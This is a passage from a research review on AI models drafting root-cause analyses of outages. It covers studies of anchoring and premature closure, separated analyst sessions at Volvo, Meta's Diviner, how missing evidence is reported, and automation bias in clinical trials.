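A model that may have caused the failure should say so at the top of its draft, and a person or a different model should check its conclusions against the original logs. Someone has to save those logs before they are deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange to have nothing stored. If the logs are gone, the draft can still report what the agent changed, but it should list the reason for the change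 as unknown.

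## Do models settle on a cause too early, and what prevents it?

Palcuie's complaint that Claude jumps to one cause does not show how often models do this, or whether stopping early is why their explanations are wrong. Researchers have given models hundreds of recorded faults with known causes and studied where the models' reasoning went wrong.

### Counting the mistakes

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, using 300 faults from two web applications that often appear in this research. Before testing the models, they reduced the telemetry to a list of alerts and mapped which components depend on which. This removed much of the practical difficulty of a real outage, so the remaining mistakes were mostly errors in reasoning.

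The study tested six open models with between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model had to return three ranked hypotheses, each naming the faulty component, the kind of fault and the path by which it spread. In some runs the model answered in one go, and in others it alternated between reasoning and looking things up, or wrote a plan and then carried it out. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing.

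The models did badly. The best, the larger of two Qwen 3 models, had the right component and the right kind of fault among its three hypotheses for 36% of the faults in the easier application and 9% in the harder one. Guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%. Letting the models investigate step by step rarely improved these scores, and it made the weakest model, Llama 3.2, much less accurate. In the easier application, Llama 3.2 included the right component 31% of the time when it answered at once and 5% when it had to plan first.

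The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* reports that the models' most common reasoning failures were inventing evidence and relying on too little evidence. The researchers read 170 outputs and listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure, then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of the models' reasoning records against the list. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's verdicts and reported an agreement of 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

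Four other failures were most clearly linked to wrong answers: anchoring, going round in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after the evidence had turned against it. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gives an example of the last failure, in which agents confirm that a service's connections are normal but don't go on to check its routing or configuration.

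Models from the big commercial laboratories made similar mistakes. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on all 335 incidents in OpenRCA, a public collection of faults with their telemetry. One agent directed each investigation while another wrote and ran the code that searched the data. Gemini did best, correctly identifying all three of the component, time and reason in 12.5% of the incidents.

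Kim and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 recurring pitfalls. In 40% of the 1,675 runs, the model mistook a symptom for the cause, typically by blaming the first unusual reading it found. In 19%, it accepted a finding without checking it against another source. Both look like premature closure. But in 71% of the runs the model misread the data, giving the numbers a coherent meaning they didn't have, and in 64% it never looked at a relevant component or measurement. Listing more hypotheses doesn't correct an error such as misreading the cache's hit rate.

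### Why the fifteen points may mislead

Riddell and colleagues got their figure by comparing runs that contained a given failure with runs that didn't. Suppose a model is right in 30% of the runs without anchoring and in 15% of the runs with it. Preventing the anchoring might not raise accuracy by 15 points, because a fault that leaves faint traces in the telemetry could make a model both stick with a poor idea and answer wrongly. The failures also came in groups, about five to a run, so other failures in the same runs may have lowered accuracy.

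Comparing runs that show a behavior with runs that don't can mislead, as excessive speculation shows. Speculative runs were right more often than the others when models alternated between reasoning and looking things up, but much less often when models planned first. This difference probably comes from errors in the runs rather than from speculation itself. About four-fifths of the speculative planning runs had also hit an error, such as running out of steps, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the speculative runs without a plan.

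Two flaws even seemed to go with better answers: basing a hypothesis on thin evidence and blaming a component that only observed the symptom. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to requiring three hypotheses per run. A run counted as correct if any of the three was right, and as flawed if any was flawed. A model confident in its first answer still had to supply two more, which were often weak, so the run could count as both correct and flawed.

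A postmortem template with three blank lines for causes would invite the same padding, even when the cause is plainly an expired certificate.

Some of these results are surely out of date. The smaller Qwen model hit an error in 87% of its planning runs, while only 4% of the runs by Kim's more capable models ran out of steps. The difficulty with reading telemetry seems more likely to last, because in Riddell's tests it hardly varied between the smallest and largest models. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, later gave GPT-5.2 78 incidents from the collection that had supplied Riddell's harder faults, and it fully solved 11. They scored the answers differently, so the two results can't be compared exactly, but the task was clearly still hard for a much stronger model.

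Anchoring may have declined more than that. The Qwen models, which reason at length before they answer, anchored less than Llama 3.2 and Command R+ when they investigated step by step. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so Riddell's charts don't show how often those models anchor.

### When the person asking already has a theory

Unlike in most real incidents, nobody suggested a cause to the models in Riddell's runs. Such a suggestion may be a shrewd guess from someone who was there, or it may be misleading.

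In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe work at Volvo, which runs driverless trucks in mines. When something goes wrong with a truck, somebody files a short ticket. Its timestamp may be off by several minutes, and it may include a theory of the cause. The rest of the evidence is a recording of several gigabytes from the truck. In early trials, a single agent latched onto the theories in the tickets and settled on the first plausible explanation.

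Their remedy was to control who sees the theory:

1. A model rewrites the ticket so that it contains only what the reporter observed, and stores the theory separately.
2. Ordinary software picks out the unusual signals in the recording, and a model condenses them into a timeline.
3. Four analysts work from the rewritten ticket and the timeline. Each is a separate session of the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and none of them sees the theory.
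4. If the ticket contained a theory, a fifth analyst tests it, looking for evidence against it as well as for it.
5. The system merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism. It then ranks them by quality and by how many analysts reached them.

The four analysts use different methods. One works backwards from the failure through a diagram of the conditions that could combine to produce it. Another uses looser techniques, including the Five Whys, and a third traces the code. The fourth looks for a recent change that could have caused the failure, and may report that it found none. It reported none in 11 of the 12 incidents on which Seegers and colleagues tested the system, which is encouraging because people readily blame the latest release.

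Incident C02 shows how a theory can affect a single agent. A truck running under a reduced speed limit stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceed its limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a margin that stops a system from flipping back and forth around a threshold. The eventual fix added hysteresis, but not to the speed control. The truck searches for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so briefly speeding up had switched off the search and hidden the edge.

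The single agent had the same model and tools as the larger system, but its ticket included the theory. All three of its hypotheses were about speed control or braking. In the larger system, an analyst that had never seen the theory traced the burst of speed to the suspended search. It could do this only because the ticket still mentioned the burst, the most important clue, after the first step removed the theory.

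In C09 the theory helped. The analyst assigned to test it produced an explanation that no other analyst found, and two Volvo engineers gave that explanation the top mark. A system that deleted people's theories would have missed it. The single agent also found the right file in that incident, so reading the theory did not obviously harm its analysis.

A wrong theory can be worth investigating. In C07, a truck was testing its protection against rolling over. It stopped because its trailer was tilted, and after a remote restart it tipped out its load at the same dangerous angle. The reporter suspected the place chosen for unloading. While disproving this, the fifth analyst examined the restart closely and found the defect. The restarted task created a new tilt monitor that reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished unloading before then. Three analysts that hadn't seen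 the theory reached the same conclusion.

Only six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, and C02 is the only one in which the single agent clearly fixed on it. One case is weak evidence, but it fits Arslan's finding that other agents' suspicions can mislead an auditor or help it. Given both results, it is sensible to keep the theory out of most of the investigation but still have someone test it.

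For the chat service, suppose an engineer writes, "The 08:40 release broke the site. Please draft the postmortem." One session could receive this version:

> The service slowed at 09:00 and back-end requests tripled. A release went out at 08:40 and a setting changed at 08:50.

Another session would receive the engineer's claim and look for evidence on both sides. The neutral version still mentions the release because its timing is a fact, and the release turned out to be half of the explanation. A model in an ordinary chat window has only one session, which has already read the claim. Before it looks at more data, it can still write down what it would expect to see from a surge, a cache failure and a bad release, though this protects less well than separate sessions.

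### What eight times the money bought

Volvo's system named the right file in one of its top three hypotheses for 10 of the 12 incidents, and the single agent did so for 8. The median cost per incident was US$8.69 for Volvo's system and US$0.94 for the single agent. Both amounts are tiny compared with an engineer's salary, so the cost matters less than whether the two-incident difference reflects a real improvement.

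Models may not settle on a cause too early. The larger system and the single agent differed over the file in only four incidents, and the larger system was right in three. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen five times in eight. The larger system had a clearer lead with its top hypothesis, which named the right file in 8 incidents, compared with 6 for the single agent, and the right function in 5, compared with 2.

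The comparison also doesn't show whether any advantage came from separating the analysts or just from making more attempts. For the price of one run of the full system, Volvo could have run the single agent eight or nine times and kept the explanations that recurred, but Seegers and colleagues didn't try this.

Agreement between analysts was a useful but unreliable guide. At least one of the two engineers accepted an explanation in nine incidents, and in eight of those the best accepted explanation had come from two or more analysts. In C02, however, only one analyst found the explanation that matched the fix, so the system ranked it third. The analysts also share a model and a timeline, so they can agree because they share a blind spot. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that a cause such as a missing message, which leaves no unusual reading, may never reach the timeline. If nobody noticed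 that the chat service's hit rate was blank, all four analysts could overlook the cache.

The system's ranking scores were useless as a measure of confidence. Across all 36 hypotheses, they had almost no correlation with the engineers' ratings (0.02). This makes the ranking look worse than it is, because the scores only compare hypotheses within one incident. The same score might rank first in a simple incident and last in a hard one. Within incidents, one engineer found the top-ranked explanation acceptable in seven cases out of nine, compared with about five expected from a random order. By the other engineer's ratings, the ranking was no better than chance. A reader could reasonably start at the top of the list, but shouldn't treat a high score as a high probability.

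The two engineers also disagreed about what counts as a correct explanation. Both knew the fix and used the same five-point scale, where 4 meant that the hypothesis identified the defect and an engineer following it would make the fix in the right place. One engineer accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing the other rejected, so they seem to have differed mostly over how much of the mechanism an explanation must get right. They gave the same mark to only 31% of the hypotheses. If Volvo had asked just one of them, the paper would have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%.

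In three incidents the system pointed to a file or module that the fix changed, but neither engineer accepted its account of what had gone wrong there. So the tally of 10 against 8 measures only success at finding where to look. Nobody rated the single agent's explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether the system's were any better.

### A panel inside one model

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, makes a model argue with itself within a single investigation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for everything else, with each test adding to the bill. A second model holds the case file and releases a finding only when the system asks the right question or orders the right test.

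One model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish the leading diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship resists expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies. After a debate, they ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. This is close to the method Heuer wanted intelligence analysts to use, but it adds probabilities, which his matrix left out.

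One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent US$3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered in the first round what a patient might swallow in a hospital, and asked him about it. He admitted drinking the sanitiser, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was US$795.

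The overall results are less dramatic:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | US$7,850 |
| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | US$4,735 |
| o3 with several panels in parallel | 85.5% | US$7,184 |

With the panel, o3 made about ten more correct diagnoses out of 304, which could be chance, but testing cost 40% less. Running several panels independently and choosing among their answers improved accuracy by more than chance would explain. A single panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

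It isn't clear which doctor on the panel produced the improvement. The models working alone had a prompt of a few lines that told them how to order tests and ask questions, so the comparison is between a bare prompt and a carefully designed one. Nori and colleagues tested versions that differed in their budgets, in whether they could order tests and in the number of panels, but no version removed only Dr. Challenger. The savings suggest that Dr. Test-Chooser and Dr. Stewardship were responsible for a good deal of the improvement, because o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable but didn't help it choose between diagnoses.

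Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026, with a score of 83% on the journal's cases. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added to it, according to a Chinese news report, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026). The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. General physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to a report from Korea, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The study didn't include specialists, who would normally handle such cases in a hospital. For a company deciding how to draft its postmortems, the contribution of the better models is more relevant than the system's lead over the doctors, because it suggests that replacing an old model may help more than adding a devil's advocate to it.

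### Alternatives, separation or better evidence

Simply telling a model to consider alternatives has the weakest support. Kim and colleagues tested this on 70 of the OpenRCA incidents by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a template that required an explicit hypothesis for each category of measurement, so that it couldn't check processors but skip memory. The model searched more widely, but it didn't find the root cause noticeably more often, because it misread the new data in much the same way as the old. In another trial, they described the common pitfalls and told the model to avoid them. It made the same mistakes, even though it acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning.

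This was a hard test for Claude Sonnet 4, which had solved only about 4% of these incidents to begin with. Even doubling its success rate would have added only three correct answers in 70 attempts. A model that reads data well might gain more from a wider search, as the panel's results with better models suggest. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the agents' shared design, rather than any one model, causes the most common pitfalls, because all five models had them. But all five used the same design, so a weakness shared by the models could explain the pitfalls equally well.

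Better evidence helped a little in the same study, though the numbers are tiny. Normally the agent in charge saw only a summary of the results from the other agent's code. When Kim and colleagues passed on the code and its full output as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one fully correct answer to three, out of 41, and GPT-5 mini went from none to two.

Giving a model more data doesn't always improve its diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues repeated their runs, removing one kind of alert each time. Removing the metrics made models worse at locating the fault, and removing the logs made them worse at identifying its type. But removing the request traces often improved the answers. The traces were long and noisy, and the models focused too much on which service had called which and neglected other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

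Gopal and Krishnan's experiment provides the strongest evidence for any remedy, because they held the data constant. Software extracted the unusual readings from each incident in advance, and GPT-5.2 got the same readings in every version of the test. In another set of 70 incidents, the faulty component had unusual readings in 69, so the evidence was usually there, but the model needed to know what it meant.

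To supply that knowledge, they gave a model the correct answers to the set of 70 and had it work out which readings should have led to those answers. From this they extracted rules about how each type of fault looks in the telemetry and how to tell it from similar faults. With these rules, GPT-5.2 fully solved 28 of 78 incidents on a sister copy of the same system, up from 11 without them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It fully solved 15 with rules that a model had written from only the names of the faults and measurements.

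They also tested a step-by-step procedure of the kind people often put in prompts. Its five steps were to list the unusual readings, group them, analyse each group, select a cause and reflect on the choice. When they deleted the procedure and only asked for a diagnosis, the number solved rose from 11 to 22. The gain wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it may be luck, but there was no sign that the procedure helped. Much of the harm seems to have come from the instruction to prefer the earliest unusual reading, because the first readings in a recording were often probably left over from the previous fault. Deleting only that instruction raised the number solved to 19.

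In a team's standing instructions, a rule drawn from the company's own incidents would be more useful than a sensible-sounding general one such as "the earliest anomaly is the cause". In the chat service's case, the general rule would point to the 08:40 release rather than the 08:50 setting, even though the outage needed both. A rule based on past incidents might explain that when a cache fails, its hit rate collapses but each message still produces one request, whereas with retries, the same request arrives several times. STCLab's notes took a similar approach.

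A company that wants better first drafts should start by giving the model a current account of how its own systems fail. When somebody has already named a cause, the company should separate the analysts. This takes one or two more sessions but guards against a mistake like C02. Asking for alternatives takes little effort and widens the search, but each alternative needs a reading that would count against it, or the model will misinterpret more data.

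A model that has been given knowledge of past faults might anchor on one of them when a system fails in a way that nobody has seen before, as an experienced engineer sometimes does. Gopal and Krishnan's test couldn't show what happens in such cases, because they extracted their rules from old incidents whose true causes someone had already established, and the new incidents involved the same types of fault. One simple precaution, which neither study tried, would be to withhold this knowledge from one of the analysts, much as Volvo withheld the reporter's theory from four of them.

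## Does reporting missing evidence help the people who read the draft?

The analysts investigating an outage can all overlook a missing reading, even if there are many of them. At 09:20, the chat service's engineers had no cache hit rate because the query had timed out. A model drafting the explanation could ignore the gap, mention it briefly or put it at the top. The right choice depends partly on why the reading is missing.

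### Four ways to have no data

| Why there is no data | Example from the chat service at 09:20 | Effect on the hypotheses | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | Why the engineer changed a setting at 08:50 | None | Ask the engineer |
| Nobody has requested it yet | The number of messages per user | None yet | Run the query |
| The query failed | The cache's hit rate | None | Rerun it for a shorter period |
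| The query worked and found nothing | A search of the log for repeated requests | Counts against retries | Check which servers and times it covered |

An observation counts against a hypothesis when the hypothesis made that observation unlikely. If the 08:40 release were making the software resend requests, a search of the log would almost certainly find repeats. Suppose such a search finds repeats in 95% of outages caused by retries and in 5% of others. At 09:20, the probability that the release caused the outage was 44%, and finding no repeats would cut it to about 4%. If the search timed out instead, the probability should stay at 44%, because a timeout is about equally likely whatever caused the outage.

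Misreading the blank hit rate could do just as much damage. The rate is blank because the query returned nothing. A model that read the blank as zero would put the probability of a cache failure at about 90%, while one that read it as "no sign of trouble in the cache" would put the probability at about 5%.

The exception is when a hypothesis would explain why the query failed. If the cache reports its own hit rate, a broken cache might be why the query timed out. But this panel had gone blank on four other mornings that month, so the timeout was a poor reason to suspect the cache.

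A query that seems to have worked can also mislead. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools that connect AI agents to scientific databases, found that the problem was often incomplete results rather than a complete failure to retrieve anything. An agent that treats a partial result as sufficient can make a scientific claim that only reflects a limit of the database. Similarly, a log search that returns only the first 500 lines might show no repeated requests because they all come later. An empty result is evidence only about the servers and minutes that the search covered.

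### How Meta's Diviner handles a failed query

Meta has built some of these distinctions into software. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has investigated several thousand incidents in the infrastructure behind the company's recommendations and rankings.

A lead model runs each investigation. It starts from the plan Meta's experts wrote for that type of incident, if there is one, and revises it as evidence arrives. Each step includes a question, where and when to look, and the expected result. Separate workers carry out the steps, and each gets only its question, the relevant background and the tools it needs.

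Before a result can become evidence, ordinary code sorts it into one of four types:

- **Data returned.** This can be evidence once the code has checked its source and scope.
- **Valid empty result.** This can count against a hypothesis, but only for the target and period that the query covered.
- **Invalid or denied request.** This is not evidence. The agent has to correct the request or report that it lacks permission.
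- **Timeout, throttling or a fault in the service queried.** This is not evidence either, but the failure stays on the record.

The lead keeps a list of hypotheses, marks each one supported, refuted or unresolved, and links each mark to the observations that justify it. Past incidents can suggest a hypothesis, but only evidence from the current incident can support it.

When the lead agent proposes a conclusion, a reviewer agent compares it with the recorded evidence. The reviewer keeps the claims that the record supports and turns the rest into questions for a further check. For example, if the lead blamed the chat service's cache without citing a hit rate, the reviewer might ask what the hit rate was between 08:55 and 09:05. Meta limits how many times this can repeat.

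If Diviner runs out of time, it returns a partial assessment that lists what remains unknown. The assessment can also point towards the right part of the system, rule out an explanation or recommend the next test. Engineers decide what to do about the incident.

### Did Diviner make recoveries faster?

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored. It gave a useful direction in 60% and none in the other 40%. If every exact answer also counts as a useful direction, Diviner gave a useful direction without identifying the exact cause in about 15% of investigations. A system that could only name a cause or give no answer would not have provided that help.

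Diviner's average groundedness score was 80%. This score measures how well its claims and its changes to the hypotheses followed the evidence it cited, not the share of reports free of unsupported claims.

Diviner's results varied with the evidence available. It found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network failures but only 25% of those involving experiments on users. Diagnosing the experiment failures requires a record of which version was running where and when. Ghosh and colleagues say that better data and tools should come before more instructions.

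In groups whose experts had written diagnostic checks for Diviner, incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when engineers used it (95% confidence interval, 46% to 58%). The reduction was between zero and 10% in groups without such checks.

Meta didn't assign incidents to Diviner at random, so something else could explain the difference. Suppose a familiar incident takes 30 minutes to fix and an unfamiliar one takes 90, with or without Diviner. If 80% of the assisted incidents are familiar but only 30% of the unassisted ones are, the assisted incidents will take 42 minutes on average and the unassisted ones will take 72. Diviner would seem to reduce the average time by 42% even though it had no effect. Teams that write good checks may also have better dashboards, and engineers may learn something from writing the checks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the incidents,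 staffing and available telemetry may have differed.

They also ran a controlled comparison, which is better evidence about diagnosis. They gave Claude the same past incidents with and without Diviner's machinery, withholding the later findings. Diviner raised the average score for the exact cause by 11 percentage points, to 30%, and cut the running time by 52%. (Mitigation time also fell by 52%, but that is a separate measure.) The score for useful direction rose by five points and groundedness fell by three, but either change could be due to chance.

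So this comparison doesn't show that sorting results and reviewing conclusions made the reports better grounded, although those steps were largely meant to do that. The version Meta uses in operation scored 11 points higher on groundedness than Claude alone, but it may have differed in other ways. Ghosh and colleagues tested Diviner's parts only together, so the better diagnoses could have come entirely from the experts' written knowledge.

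A model scored the investigations. To check it, two experts scored a sample without seeing the model's scores, settled their disagreements and compared their results with the model's. Ghosh and colleagues don't report the size of the sample or how closely the scores agreed. The agreement matters because experts can differ a lot on such questions, as Volvo's two engineers did.

### Wrong answers and ignored warnings

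Ghosh and colleagues want Diviner to report missing evidence because they think a wrong answer usually does more harm than an unresolved one. An engineer who receives an unresolved result keeps investigating, but a plausible wrong answer may lead them to spend half an hour on the wrong system first.

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at Westermo, which makes network devices, to assess a model's explanations of two failed tests. The practitioners warned that a wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after everyone had put the report aside. One said that if the agent says something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". A model that mistakes a failed query for an empty result could easily say that something looks normal.

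Reporting what remains unresolved can also help readers find the true cause when the model has blamed the wrong one. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examined investigations in which a model, Qwen3.7-Plus, blamed the wrong component. In 84% to 95% of them, the model had considered the true cause. A draft that reports only the model's final hypothesis would often leave that cause out.

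But the same practitioners at Westermo found remarks about the agent's retrieval limits confusing, and thought the sections on assumptions and limitations could start out hidden. A long list of caveats also adds to the "wall of text" that Beth Adele Long complained about. And caveats can protect the author without helping the reader. A draft that ends with "other causes cannot be ruled out" can never be entirely wrong, but the engineer still has to work out what those causes are.

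Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested a system of the same name that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. ARGUS reports missing evidence in a collapsed block at the end of each report, which lists the queries that succeeded and those that failed. The researchers introduced ten faults in a test system, and ARGUS named the right cause every time, although seven of its 82 queries failed.

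They then interviewed six on-call engineers. One described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't fetch a software image. The image was missing because an automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted it. Nothing in the report showed that this explanation was incomplete, because ARGUS had no access to that account and a list of failed queries can't include queries the agent had no way to make.

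ARGUS also gives each diagnosis a confidence label, which code calculates from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of background sources that contributed. A diagnosis can therefore get the top label even if ARGUS never checked where the cause was. Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. Senja and colleagues suggest that the label measures the quality of the evidence, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

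These interviews help find problems with a report, but they can't show whether a caveat changes anyone's diagnosis. Most experiments that can show this are from medicine. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in operations, separates direct evidence from research transferred from other fields. That separation is sensible here because an engineer with a doubtful diagnosis can often run another query within a minute, while a doctor in an experiment usually has a fixed set of facts.

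### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

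Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original advice, and the rest got a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients.

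The planted errors lowered the physicians' scores for diagnostic reasoning by 14 percentage points, after adjustment, and the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses by 18. These averages seem to include the three patients with sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it.

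Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong suggestions made them less accurate than they were without help. Correct suggestions helped them a great deal.

These experiments support the worry about plausible wrong answers, but they don't show that caveats would have prevented the mistakes, because none of them compared advice with and without caveats.

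### Confidence scores

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) made such a comparison in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least certain about. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

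None of the scores made people more accurate. Participants without scores got 66% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 62% and 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step of the reasoning made people check less. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. Perhaps the detailed scores made people think somebody had already done the checking.

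The model's stated uncertainty was often too low even when it was wrong, so better scores might have helped more. But any such score can only help so much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score. Similarly, an engineer who reads "49%" has good reason to doubt the diagnosis but can't tell from the number whether it is right.

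### Lists of alternatives

The evidence is also mixed on whether a list of other possible causes is more useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's help as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

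The list of diagnoses raised radiologists' accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over working without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points. Radiologists with the list were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was also wrong. When the AI gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, the figures were 25% and 31%.

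The list's poor result may have come mostly from the quality of GPT-4's answers, which were worse in that format. Its first choice was right for 13 of the 20 patients when it wrote a list and for 16 when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. On those, radiologists scored 96% with the list, 94% with the reasoning and 78% without AI. This smaller comparison leaves out the patients for whom the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it can't settle whether lists themselves are bad for readers.

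The reader's experience seems to matter too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from language models helped physicians with less experience but not specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. A note that the 08:50 setting is unranked, like the one in the chat service's 09:20 draft, could help prevent this.

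### Asking what is unknown

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, come closest to testing whether thinking about missing evidence helps. They first asked 134 students to answer trivia questions, estimate how likely they were to be right and list their reasons. On the questions where they listed reasons, they were 67% confident on average but right only 62% of the time. Students whose reasons concerned what they didn't know were less overconfident. This was only a correlation, and perhaps students who already felt unsure thought of more unknowns.

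In two later experiments, they therefore told some people to list unknowns before saying how confident they were. This reduced overconfidence more than the standard remedy of considering the alternative. It also didn't change confidence on topics where people weren't overconfident, whereas a general warning to be careful might.

Walters and colleagues expected the two remedies to work differently. Considering the alternative can lead someone to change a wrong answer, and in an older experiment it raised accuracy from 63% to 70%. Listing unknowns should only make the person less sure of their current answer. If so, a draft that lists what is missing can keep an engineer from trusting the ranking too much, but the engineer still needs the missing reading to correct the ranking.

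The participants also had to think of the unknowns themselves, and reading somebody else's list may reduce overconfidence less. A company could apply the method more directly by having the model list the unknowns before it estimates any probabilities. Walters and colleagues tested only people, so it's unclear whether this would make a model less overconfident.

### Caveats that engineers can act on

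A general disclaimer on the chat service's draft might read:

> AI wrote this analysis and may have made mistakes. Some data was unavailable, and other causes are possible.

All of this is true, but it would be equally true of every draft the company receives. It gives the engineer no reason to check this one more carefully than yesterday's, and no idea where to start. A useful caveat names the missing item, the hypotheses it would separate and the way to get it. The note on the hit rate in the 09:20 draft can be cut to this:

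> The cache's hit rate is missing because the query timed out. A collapsed rate would point to a cache failure, while a normal rate would point to the 08:40 release. The next step is to rerun the query for only 08:55 to 09:05.

This caveat is only about 20 words longer than the disclaimer. Unlike a confidence score, it gives the engineer a way to find out which explanation is right. The experiments give some reason to expect it to work better, though none tested a caveat like this one.

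The format also helps the model decide what to leave out. An engineer in the middle of an outage doesn't need to hear about a missing reading if no possible value would change the ranking or the next action. The practitioners at Westermo understandably found the agent's retrieval limits confusing when nobody had explained what they meant for the diagnosis. "The search for repeated requests covered only the first two minutes, so retries could have started later" is more useful to an engineer than "The log tool returned 500 lines" because it explains how the same limit affects the diagnosis.

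The model should report missing evidence beside the ranking if it could change the next action. Participants in Jansson and colleagues' study wanted to see low or medium confidence early, even though they were happy to hide the section on limitations. Other missing evidence can go further down, for whoever writes the postmortem.

Sometimes the missing evidence would take too long to collect. If counting the messages per user would take an hour, the draft should give that estimate and recommend the five-minute rollback first, provided the rollback is safe. If nobody recorded the evidence, the model can suggest a substitute. For example, if there is no record of the hit rate, engineers could search the back end's log for repeated requests.

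Someone also has to know how to carry out the check. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Sylvain Kalache argues that engineers who leave routine incidents to AI will be out of practice when it fails on a hard one. His claim that complex outages will take longer to resolve is only a prediction, and he works for Rootly, a company that offers simulated incidents for practice. Still, an engineer who hasn't queried the cache for six months may well have forgotten how. The practitioners at Westermo asked for direct links to the logs, and a link to the query that timed out would let the engineer rerun it from the draft.

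## Can the behaviour be trained, or must it be imposed from outside the model?

An engineer investigating a failure at 09:20 has no time to remind a model to mention the missing hit rate. Either the model must mention it without being asked, or something outside the model must ensure that the explanation includes it.

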